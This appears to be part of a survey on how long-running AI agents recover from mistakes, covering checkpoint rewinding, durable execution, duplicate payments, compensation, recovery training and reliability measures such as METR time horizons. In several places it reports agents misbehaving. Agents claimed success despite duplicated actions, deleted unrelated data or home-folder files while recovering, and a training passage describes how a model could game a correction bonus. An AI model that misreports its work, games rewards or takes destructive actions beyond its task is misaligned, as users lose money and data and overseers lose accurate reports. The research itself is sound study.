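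In their first experiment, an agent had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the correct value for each square. The researchers froze 319 runs after an agent entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued each run from four versions of the record. The wrong value was still in the grid in all four. The score is the share of the next two or three unsolved squares that were correct at the end.

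| Record given to the model | Correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original record, including the mistake | 50% |
| Record altered to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |
| Original record plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Original record plus a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value | 66% |

The altered record contained the correct value, yet the models did worse with it than with the original. They may have treated the square as finished and moved on, but Pakhomov and colleagues leave the reason open. The 66% shows the benefit of an accurate diagnosis from outside, which an agent may be unable to produce itself. The 24-step limit may also have affected the results, since 71% of the runs reached it.

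The second experiment used AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. The researchers froze runs just after an agent had changed a database, then varied whether the change was really there and whether the agent's record reported success or failure. When the change was missing, a false report of success lowered the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change was there, a true report of success raised the share from 38% to 49%. A harness that shortens or edits an agent's history should therefore keep a mistake on record until the agent has repaired its effects.

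### Rewinding context and files together

A harness can avoid such mismatches by saving the context and the files at the same moment and restoring them together. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that does this. Its checkpoint at step t is the pair

d_t = (c_t, s_t)

where c_t is the agent's context and s_t is the state of its workspace, the folder of files it is working on.

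1. The software saves a checkpoint at every model call.
2. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it asks for a list of checkpoints. Each entry summarises what the agent did next and which files changed.
3. The agent chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned, such as an assumption that proved false and what to try instead.
4. The software restores the files and the context from that moment. It reads the earlier model replies and tool results from a log, so no command runs a second time.
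5. It adds the new note and any notes from earlier rewinds to the context, and the agent continues.

The note does the job of a reflection in Reflexion, but a rewinding agent can keep the part of its work that was sound.

Zhuang and colleagues also built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering assignments adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each assignment has 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. When an agent submits its work, it learns only about the first requirement it has not met. A run ends when the agent meets every requirement, or when five submissions in a row fail the same requirement.

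The requirements affect each other. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from the history of a code repository and recover work that colleagues lost when someone deleted their branches. Removing the passwords involves purging old data that no branch uses, including the lost work. If the agent removes the passwords first, it permanently destroys that work.

The table shows the share of assignments that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini completed with each of four strategies, averaged over three runs.

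| Strategy after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Reset everything and restart, with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, while a second model blocks actions it considers unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one assignment, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then catalogue a set of image files, leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. With the first strategy, it repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It could not recreate them exactly and met nine of the ten requirements. Restarting restored the original files but discarded the repaired library, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same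 mistake, then went back to just before it ran the catalogue program. This restored the original files and kept the repaired library. The agent then used the right setting and met all ten requirements.

Zhuang and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. With GPT-5.4, the success rate fell from 87.8% to 65.9% when the software restored only the files. It fell to 43.9% when the software restored only the context, well below the 62.2% that the agent reached without rewinding. Restoring only the context leaves the agent with a record that describes files that have since changed, much like the false records in Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments. When the software restored both but left out the note, the success rate was 51.2%, probably because the agent had forgotten what went wrong and often repeated it.

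Rewinding also helped when agents started from the same failed state. The researchers took 50 runs that had ended in repeated failure and continued each one twice from identical copies, once with rewinding and once without. Agents completed 15 of the 50 runs with rewinding and four without it.

MettleBench probably suits rewinding better than most work does. The same team designed MettleBench and AgentRewind, and many of the benchmark's tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, although each task can be solved without going back. On the standard Terminal-Bench 2.0, the agent solved 83.1% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% when it simply continued, a difference of four tasks. On MettleBench, the agent also learned whenever a submission failed, so the results don't show whether it would know when to rewind without that signal. The researchers also didn't limit the computation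 each strategy could use.

AgentRewind restores only the workspace. It does not undo emails the agent has sent or changes it has made on other servers. If the web shop's database ran on a separate server, rewinding to step 2 would restore the old price function but leave the wrong prices in the database. The agent's restored context would also have no record of the import, unless the agent had mentioned it in the note.

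### Resuming after a crash

A long run can also stop when the agent has done nothing wrong, for instance because a computer restarts. Durable execution lets the run resume without repeating finished work. Prakash (2026) explains in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* that the software records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again from the beginning, but it reuses the recorded results and carries out only the steps that don't have one.

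Prakash's example is an agent that keeps a manufacturer stocked with parts. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. If the agent lost its record during those weeks, it might collect new quotes and order the parts again. Recording results is especially useful for language models because, as morling.dev's *building durable execution engine with sqlite* points out, model calls are slow and costly and can give a different answer when repeated.

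Durable execution is becoming available for ordinary coding agents. Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026) announces an experimental package for building agents that survive crashes. After a crash in Pi, Earendil's standard coding agent, the user has to check what happened and tell the agent to continue. Vercel's *Making every harness durable* advertises similar protection for Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi.

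Durable execution does not ensure that completed steps are correct, because the software records whatever a step returned, including a wrong result. If the web-shop agent crashed just after the import, it would resume with the import marked as complete and the wrong prices still in the database. Recorded facts can also go out of date. In Prakash's example, the supplier may raise the price after the agent has placed the order.

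The agent's computer can also crash after an action takes effect but before it records the result. If this happens just after the supplier accepts an order, the step looks unfinished after the restart, so the agent may place the order again.

### How a retry becomes a second payment

Many online services prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a unique code that the sender attaches to a request. If two requests arrive with the same key, the service carries out the first and answers the second with the stored result. An ordinary program can resend exactly the same request, but a language model writes it again and may make up a new key, in which case the service treats it as a new request.

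*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen after a rollback. An agent transfers $500 to Bob under a reference number it generated. A later step crashes, and the harness restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent no longer has a record of paying Bob, so it makes the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank accepts both. In a test with a simulated bank, Claude Code running Qwen3-32B paid twice in all ten runs with a rollback and in none of the ten without one. The researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs. They also found user reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in 12 agent frameworks.

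An agent that remembers its first attempt can check whether that attempt worked before trying again. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares two runs in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. Both times, the first payment went through but the app returned an error. In one run, the agent looked up its payments, found the $200 and went on to the next person. In the other, it paid the first coworker again before checking. Both runs passed the benchmark's tests, which checked only that everyone had received a payment of $200.

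Checking whether an action went through doesn't always tell an agent whether to retry it, because the request may still be in transit. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services, including billing and email. The strongest models, instructed to do everything exactly once, repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs when the request had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost. But when the request was still in transit, they checked, found no sign of it and sent another in 56% of runs.

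Li proves that no amount of checking can rule out such duplicates if the delay has no known limit. Suppose an agent always retries within ten minutes if it finds no sign of the first request. Retrying is correct if that request was lost, but if it was delayed by 20 minutes, the agent sees the same thing for the first ten minutes, so it retries and both requests take effect. Sending the retry with the same key as the first request avoids the problem, because the service ignores whichever request arrives second.

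When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, the agents used keys in 98% of runs, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first request or changed it in the second. Agents seldom report these errors. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task.

Both of these studies introduced the faults deliberately, whereas Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for failures that arose naturally in recorded AppWorld runs. AppWorld agents write short programs that can make several changes in one run, such as adding an item to a cart and then placing an order. If the program fails halfway, the first changes have already taken effect. The agent sees the error, rewrites the program and often repeats those changes.

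In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent did further harm while recovering. Trofimov and Novikov estimate a rate of 24.6% (about 16% to 34%) after adjusting for how they sampled the cases. Twenty of the 30 agents duplicated something, four deleted data unrelated to the task, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The harm remained at the end of all 30 runs. The rate may not apply to other work, because nearly all the cases came from one shopping app and few involved models from 2026.

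Keys may help less when an agent rewrites a whole program than when it repeats a single request. In a pilot with 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, label each operation so that the software could recognise repeats. The model gave repeated operations new labels, and the harm did not fall. Li's agents used keys much more reliably, perhaps because many of the models were stronger or their requests were simpler.

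The harness could instead recognise a repeat by its content. In the recorded runs, this check would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But it would also have flagged legitimate repeats in 30 runs, for example when an agent had emptied a cart and needed to add the same product again. It would be safer for the harness to create a key for each intended payment and store it where a rollback can't erase it.

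### What compensation requires

If a duplicate payment does go through, the remedy is compensation, a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one, such as a refund. The agent must know which of its actions took effect, and the service must offer a way to reverse them that the agent has permission to use. In the web shop, the agent can restore the old prices only if someone kept a copy. If customers have already ordered at the wrong prices, it has to deal with those orders separately.

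Compensation can also cause harm. An agent that deletes what it takes to be a duplicate may delete the original, and four of the harmful recoveries in Trofimov and Novikov's sample were unwanted deletions. Even a correct refund doesn't erase the mistake completely. Li still counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer had paid twice until the refund.

Agents are poor at this kind of repair. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 real agent mistakes from customer-service tasks and simulated apps. They restored the state just after each mistake and had up to 12 models continue from there. For a complete recovery, a model had to correct the mistake, finish the task and avoid damaging anything else. In tasks with a simulated customer, the model also had to tell the customer about the mistake.

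Before testing any model, the researchers looked for a way to correct each of the 129 mistakes. They found one for 57, proved that 15 were impossible to correct with the available tools, and could not determine whether the other 57 could be corrected. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completely recovered in 16% of its attempts without help and in 27% when given a description of the mistake and a plan for repairing it. These rates include mistakes that no agent could have corrected. For mistakes with a known correction, the best rate with a plan was 54%.

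Being told the location of a mistake made little difference to most of the models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it helped strong models considerably on desktop tasks. GPT-6.1-sol's results fit that earlier finding. In customer-service tasks, it corrected 24% of the mistakes without help, 37% when told the location and 42% with a repair plan. The weaker models may have understood where the mistake was but been unable to work out how to reverse it.

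Deletions were especially hard to undo. When an agent had deleted a record in one of the simulated apps, models with a repair plan restored it in only 2 of 60 attempts, although a way to do so existed. In 30 runs that the researchers analysed state by state, they could pinpoint when nine mistakes became impossible to correct. Each became uncorrectable as soon as the agent took the wrong action, so only preventing that action would have helped. The agent could still have corrected 14 others at the end of the run.

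Agents may not try to undo a mistake. *Lost in Recovery* found that the reasons computer-use agents gave for their actions after a disturbance had little in common with instructions for reversing it. In SecondChance, 40 of the 84 app runs that passed the task's own tests left the original mistake uncorrected, and some of these mistakes were duplicate payments.

### Reports of recovery in real use

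In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched for public reports of people using any of eight recovery mechanisms in real work rather than in benchmarks. The mechanisms include resuming a stopped run, undoing changes and approving an action before it happens. The study covers 50 systems: 26 coding harnesses, 12 systems for running long-lived agents and 12 research prototypes.

The search turned up 128 such reports, all about the coding harnesses and long-lived agents. The run recovered fully in 19 of them and partially in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome of the other 10 was unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint worked fully in one of 27 reports. Typically, users had to delete leftover lock files by hand before they could resume, or the session came back without its settings. Rollback worked fully in one of 15 reports.

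Several of these mechanisms worked as designed and still left the user worse off. A user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and lost some of their own unsaved changes with it. In Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but left those of its helper agents. A Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" to get a stuck installation moving, and the agent then ran a command that deleted files in their home folders.

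Logs had the best record. They led to a full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and never failed outright, because people could use them to find out what had happened and repair the damage themselves. Requests for human approval led to a full recovery in 7 of 22 reports and failed in 9.

These figures are not failure rates, so one full recovery in 27 reports doesn't mean that resuming fails 26 times out of 27. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from a user is an issue posted on GitHub, and people who lose work are more likely to post one than people whose undo button works. The study also records at most one outcome for each mechanism in each system, however many people use it. AI models did the initial classification, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final label against the evidence.

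The study gives firmer evidence about which mechanisms exist. None of the 38 coding harnesses and long-lived agent systems had a mechanism to compensate for an agent's effects on outside services. Two of them, Langflow and Letta, could clean up their own partial records when a later step failed. Compensation had been tested on benchmarks in three of the research prototypes, but Hapuarachchi, who co-authored one of the prototypes, found no report of anyone using it in practice. An agent in one of the 38 systems can still issue a refund with an ordinary tool call, but the system doesn't link a payment to its refund or trigger the refund when a later step fails.

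## Training models to recover

Developers can train a model to respond better to its mistakes, whereas prompts, harnesses and checkpoints leave the model unchanged. Training has improved recovery in small models, with large gains on obvious errors and much smaller gains on mistakes the model has to discover itself.

### What flawless demonstrations leave out

The simplest way to train an agent is to have the model imitate an expert's successful runs. Training makes each recorded action more likely in the situation where the expert took it. If the expert makes no mistakes, the recording never shows what to do after one. In a flawless run of the web shop task, the expert finds the German importer and then writes a function that handles both number formats. The database never holds a wrong price, so the model cannot learn from this run how to restore the right ones.

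Training on flawless demonstrations can lower the error rate e in the formula for compounding errors, but it gives the model no practice at noticing mistakes (d) or repairing them (r). When the model does make a mistake, it faces a situation unlike those in its training.

### Mistakes in the training examples

One remedy is to train on runs that contain a mistake and its correction. In an example from *Agentic-DPO* (2026), an agent looks up a customer called Alice and gets her user number. The software then inserts a wrong step, in which the agent passes this number to a tool for finding products and gets an error. In the next step, the agent notes that the call failed and uses the number to find Alice's order. Training makes this last step more likely, given everything before it.

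The model might never make the inserted mistake on its own. *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from the model's own failures. The method first collects good and bad runs, as the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) explains. The model finds the earliest wrong action in a bad run, and the software joins the run up to that point to the matching remainder of a good one. In the web shop, the joined run would follow the failed attempt through the search for the price function, then switch to the correct edit. The method depends on finding the earliest wrong action, which even strong models often fail to do.

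*ReTerm* (2026) lets a smaller model's attempt at a terminal task fail completely. The software then restores the state in which the attempt ended, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continues from there. The smaller model trains on the stronger model's steps. These examples can include the repair of damaged files, which is missing from runs that switch course at the first mistake. *Agent-Reflex* also trains on repaired runs.

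Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, built a training set of more than 50,000 runs, about 80% of which included a tool failure. They cut off each faulty run at its first failure and had GPT-5 write the rest. In these continuations, for instance, the agent responds to a timeout by waiting, checking its inputs and trying again, but if the service rejects its access key, it stops and reports the problem. While the trained model works, PALADIN also matches the failures it meets to the most similar of about 55 prepared examples and supplies the corresponding remedies.

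The table shows how often four models recovered from tool failures in simulated tasks.

| Base model | No added training | Trained on successful runs only | PALADIN without the prepared remedies | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

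For three of the models, training on successful runs improved recovery only a little, and training on runs with failures improved it much more. Llama gained just as much from successful runs. The prepared remedies added another 15 to 31 percentage points. A good list of remedies helped at least as much as the training did. In a comparison method, models that chose from prepared remedies without PALADIN's training recovered more often than the trained models did without the remedies (76.3% against 61.4% for Gemma).

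Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN keeps 95.2% of its recovery performance on tools it has not seen. But their recovery rates for unseen errors are identical to their main results for all four models, so the unseen-error rates are probably not a separate measurement. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the scores may partly reflect how closely a model imitates GPT-5.

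### Rewarding whole runs

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own mistakes and learns from how its runs turn out. It attempts a task several times, and a program scores each finished run. GRPO, a widely used method, compares each run's reward R with the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the attempts at the same task:

advantage = (R − μ) / σ

Training makes the steps of a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

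Suppose an agent attempts the web-shop task eight times and receives a reward of 1 if both the code and the prices are right at the end, and 0 otherwise. Two runs succeed. In one, the agent avoids the bad edit. In the other, it makes the edit, sees the importer test fail, and repairs the code and the database. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful run has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed run has an advantage of −0.58. Backtracking increases a run's advantage only if it leads to success. If the agent corrects the function but leaves the wrong prices in place, the run gets −0.58, the same as if the agent had never noticed the problem.

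If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This often happens on long, difficult tasks. In *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate on hard software tasks by 6.2 percentage points, while a method that added guidance from a second model raised it by 15.2. Both figures are for tasks used in training, so they do not show whether the model would also improve on new tasks.

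Rewarding an agent for the outcome of a run can improve it without making it better at recovering from mistakes. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) first tested Qwen3-8B without any extra training. An AI judge found mistakes in 84% of its runs, and the model later repaired only 18.7% of its wrong steps. They then trained it with Reinforce++, which uses this kind of reward, and its average score on two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL-v3 and τ²-Bench, rose from 39.6 to 41.3. The model made fewer mistakes, but the share it repaired hardly changed.

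### Rewarding the correction

Another approach starts separate training attempts just after a mistake. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for failed tool calls. Suppose an agent has to list a customer's open requests and calls a tool with the status "active". A second model, trained to imitate the error messages of real software, replies that the status should be "OPEN". The agent then continues from this point several times, and GRPO compares the continuations. The agent can learn from the error even if all its original attempts failed, as long as some continuations are better than others.

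On the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, Qwen3-8B scored 28.8% without training, 42.8% after ordinary GRPO and 46.8% after Fission-GRPO. With the same number of training updates, Fission-GRPO scored 5.0 points higher than ordinary GRPO in one comparison and 2.4 points higher in another. Fission-GRPO also raised the model's recovery rate after an error by an average of 5.7 percentage points over ordinary GRPO.

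The content of the error messages affected the score, which was 44.0% when Zhang and colleagues replaced the messages with a single general one. They instructed the second model not to reveal the answer, but one of their examples of an acceptable message states the required value, which is more help than many real services give.

The training used invented tools, and the gains carried over to the customer-service tasks of τ-bench and τ²-Bench. Qwen3-8B did better with Fission-GRPO than with GRPO in all five areas tested, including a rise from 39.1% to 51.3% on τ-bench's retail tasks. Li and Cai got weaker results when they used the same method with other training data. Qwen3-8B's average score on their two benchmarks rose from 39.6 to 42.0, but Qwen3-4B's fell from 33.2 to 32.0.

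ReflectPO, Li and Cai's own method, also covers mistakes that produce no error message.

1. The model attempts a task eight times.
2. The software looks for a point where runs that had been identical split up and went on to earn different scores.
3. A stronger model compares a low-scoring branch with a better one and writes a hint.
4. The software restores the low-scoring run at a point after the split, adds the hint and lets the model continue.
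5. The new steps earn a reward based on the new score minus the old one. The software removes the hint before it updates the model, so the model learns to act without it.

In one training task, the agent had to check pending product reviews, add a new review and delete an old one. It deleted the old review and declared the job finished, scoring 0.75. The hint was about a pending review that the agent had not checked. With the hint, the agent scored 0.917, so its new steps earned a reward proportional to the 0.167 increase. If the score had fallen, training would have made those steps less likely. The software also looks for runs in which the agent repeats itself, and the stronger model writes a hint for leaving the loop.

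ReflectPO raised the average score from 33.2 to 36.6 for Qwen3-4B and from 39.6 to 45.4 for Qwen3-8B. The training tasks came from separate simulated environments, so the gains carried over to new tasks, though unevenly. On τ²-Bench's telecom tasks, Qwen3-4B improved from 14.4% to 26.3%, but Qwen3-8B did not improve. Recovery improved only slightly. With ReflectPO, Qwen3-8B repaired about one in five of its wrong steps, 2.5 percentage points more than with Reinforce++.

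### Recovery by a robot arm

A simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can fully show what an agent has damaged, which text-based tools rarely do. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Replan for Error Recovery*, used a simulator to train a 2-billion-parameter model to direct a robot arm that sorts objects into containers. They tested it on 1,503 new tasks. A third started from the beginning, a third from partway through, and a third just after an error. In the error cases, an object was in the wrong place, the arm was blocking the camera, or something the robot needed was missing.

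Ordinary success means that every object ends up where it belongs. Strict success also requires that the robot never picks up an irrelevant object or puts anything in the wrong place, and that it declares the task finished. A robot that drops a cup into the wrong box and then moves it to the right one can still achieve ordinary success, but not strict success. Strict success is therefore a poor measure of how well a robot repairs its mistakes, but it is useful for tasks where mistakes cannot be undone.

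The table compares the trained model with two much larger ones. Short tasks have up to ten subtasks and long ones have more. The last two columns cover only the tasks that started with an error.

| Model | Short: success | Short: strict | Long: success | Long: strict | Corrected the initial error | Strict success after an initial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.4% | 12.5% | 41.6% | 18.4% | 49.1% | 11.8% |
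| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.4% | 30.2% | 45.0% | 24.2% | 57.7% | 26.6% |
| Small model, imitation only | 24.1% | 11.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% | 42.5% | 8.6% |
| Small model, with reinforcement learning | 38.9% | 23.3% | 29.4% | 18.5% | 65.5% | 22.2% |

Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the small model's strict success rate on both short and long tasks. The trained model also corrected the initial error more often than either large model, but it usually failed to finish the task cleanly afterwards.

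About 70% of the gain in corrections came from blocked-camera errors, where the correction rate rose from 41% to 89%. These are the easiest errors to learn to correct because the remedy is always to return the arm to its resting position, and every model's prompt included this instruction. The correction rate for misplaced objects rose only from 27% to 40%.

The training carried over to two other simulators and a real robot, with ten trials per task. After reinforcement learning, the real robot moved its arm out of the camera's view in 79% of the cases where it needed to, compared with none before.

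### Which steps deserve the credit

A single reward for a whole run does not show which steps led to it. In the web-shop example, the run in which the model made the bad edit and repaired it has an advantage of 1.73, so training makes both the bad edit and the repair more likely. Training on a failed run can likewise make a sensible check less likely, along with the mistake. In longer runs, more steps share the same reward, regardless of what each contributed.

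Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the robot model with only a reward for the whole run. Strict success fell from 10.6% after imitation to 8.1% or 9.5%, depending on the algorithm. With added rewards for individual steps, it rose to 20.9%. With only the whole-run reward, the model corrected more of the initial errors than it had after imitation, but it finished the rest of the task without new errors less often.

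ReflectPO estimates the value of a step by comparing the runs that took it with those that did something else at the same point:

advantage of a step = average score of the runs that took it − average score of all runs that reached that point

Suppose an agent begins eight web-shop runs identically. In five it then deletes every comma, and those runs score 0.2 on average. In the other three it checks the country first, and those score 0.8. The average over all eight is 0.425, so deleting the commas has an advantage of −0.225 and checking the country has an advantage of 0.375. Adding this calculation to Reinforce++ raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 41.3 to 43.2. Adding practice at recovery as well, as ReflectPO does, raised it to 45.4. Almost half of ReflectPO's gain over Reinforce++ therefore came from better credit assignment.

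The calculation gets less precise as tasks get longer. Eight runs can split at no more than seven points, however many steps they contain. All the steps between one split and the next get the same advantage, so in a run of several hundred steps, most steps get the same credit as many others.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring the state of the table after every step. The score is the progress so far minus penalties for misplaced or wrongly held objects, and the reward for each pick or place is the resulting change in the score. Putting a candlestick in the wrong box lowers the score by one point in total, and taking it out again restores that point. However, someone has to write a program to detect errors in each task. For the web shop, that program would need the correct German prices.

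### Needless self-doubt

If training gave a bonus for every correction, a model could earn it by making a mistake on purpose and fixing it, or by "correcting" a step that was right. Wang and colleagues score a mistake and its repair so that they add up to zero. The reward for Scout, the small model that labels the steps of a run, similarly guards against labeling every step as wrong.

ReflectPO rewards a correction only if the final score rises. This discourages harmful corrections but does not penalise needless checks that leave the score unchanged. Wang and colleagues' reward also favours runs with fewer steps, which discourages pointless checks but might discourage useful ones too.

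Training examples that use hindsight may also teach a model to distrust reasonable steps, because they can interrupt the agent at a step that looked reasonable at the time. To avoid this, *RIPPLE* (2026), a method for coding agents, leaves out mistakes that become visible only later in the run. The model that marks where to intervene reads the run only up to that point. This model scored 0.84 on a scale that combines missed mistakes and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, slightly below the 0.90 scored by a model that read the whole run.

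Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harm on tasks that went smoothly, and the share of tasks that Qwen3-8B solved without error rose by 1.75 percentage points. But neither they nor Li and Cai report how often their trained models interrupted correct work. Even a few such interruptions could matter on a long task, as the earlier false-alarm calculation shows.

### Does general training already teach recovery?

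Developers already use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, but the small-model studies suggest that this alone often doesn't teach a model to recover from errors. Training with Reinforce++ left Qwen3-8B's recovery almost unchanged. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning without the tasks that started with an error, the robot model's ordinary success still rose from 19.0% to 25.0%, but the share of initial errors it corrected fell from 42.5% to 39.1%.

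Larger models recover better. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from more than half of its errors on BFCL v4, compared with about 20% for Qwen3-8B. In the robot tests, Qwen3.8-Max moved the arm away from the camera in 86% of cases, while the small model never did before its training. These models differ in size, data and training method, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In ToolMaze, recovery also improved more slowly with model size than ordinary success did.

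Training that isn't aimed at error recovery can still change how an agent responds to errors. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fill in missing parts of programs before teaching it to act as an agent. This agent and one without the extra training both encountered error messages in about nine out of ten runs. The agent with the extra training made 7.4 edits per solved task instead of 3.3, took 23.6 steps instead of 15.1, and scored higher overall. The additional edits are consistent with a habit of testing and revising, but some may have been unnecessary.

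Zhang and colleagues, Li and Cai, and Wang and colleagues all trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, for a few hundred updates each. Leading models are much larger and receive far more training, so they may make enough mistakes during training to learn recovery without exercises designed to teach it.

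## How reliable long-running agents are in practice

The best agents of late 2026 can complete some tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, up from a few minutes in 2023. Reliability has improved more slowly. Agents still fail a large share of long tasks, get different results when they repeat a task, and do worst on work that no program can check.

### From minutes to a day

On the first benchmarks for agents, the best models failed most of the tasks. *WebArena* (2023) tests agents on working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people. On *OSWorld* (2024), a test of ordinary desktop programs, the best model completed 12% and people completed 72%. On *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, Claude 2 fixed 2%.

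SWE-bench scores then rose quickly. A commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, put the best score at about 64% in April 2025 and 75% that August. Rahman and colleagues' best single agent reached 76.8%. These scores are not strictly comparable with Claude 2's, because they come from SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked for faulty tasks. Claude 2 also wrote each fix in one reply without running any code, while later models worked as agents that could run tests and try again.

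A fix can pass the tests and still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that software maintainers rejected half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests. They cited poor code quality and departures from the project's conventions.

METR's time horizons show the same progress on a single scale. GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and the best models reached about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (January 2026) reported a doubling time of around seven months in its original data, which covered 2019 to 2025.

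The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In the task set that METR used before November, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with this kind of uncertainty included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's working speeds would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If the newest tasks have the same problem, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

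A 27-hour task is not the same as 27 hours of an employee's work, because METR times skilled people who don't know the code or the project. Someone familiar with the project would often finish sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and can be scored by a program, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

### Four successes out of five

A 50% chance of success is too low for most work, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. Under Ord's half-life formula, in which the risk of failure per minute is constant, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates for three models.

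| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if the risk were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 | 4 h 40 min |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 date from February 2026, shortly before METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the model's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ratio of 13.8 is therefore very rough, but all three models lose more of their horizon than a constant risk would predict.

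As with the Weibull curve, a mixture of easier and harder tasks could explain this. Length is also a poor guide to difficulty on short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian used METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Difficulty rose steadily only beyond 30 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within the range where difficulty barely changes, so a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot.

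If a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours had a constant risk of failure per hour, its 80% horizon would be 8.7 hours. With GPT-5's ratio of 80% to 50% horizon, it would be about five hours, and with Claude Opus 4.6's ratio, about two. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five should probably give it tasks of a few hours at most, even if it sometimes completes much longer ones.

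METR does not publish 99% horizons. It would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the test, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

A success rate does not show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or whether anyone could have predicted the failure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability, in four groups, based on ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

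| Group | What it covers | What Rabanser and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources | Outcomes vary widely in all models |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request | High for tool failures and new formats, uneven for rephrased requests |
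| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and is higher for successes than for failures | Confidence matches average results better than before, but is not reliably higher for successes |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violation is | Recent models break fewer rules |

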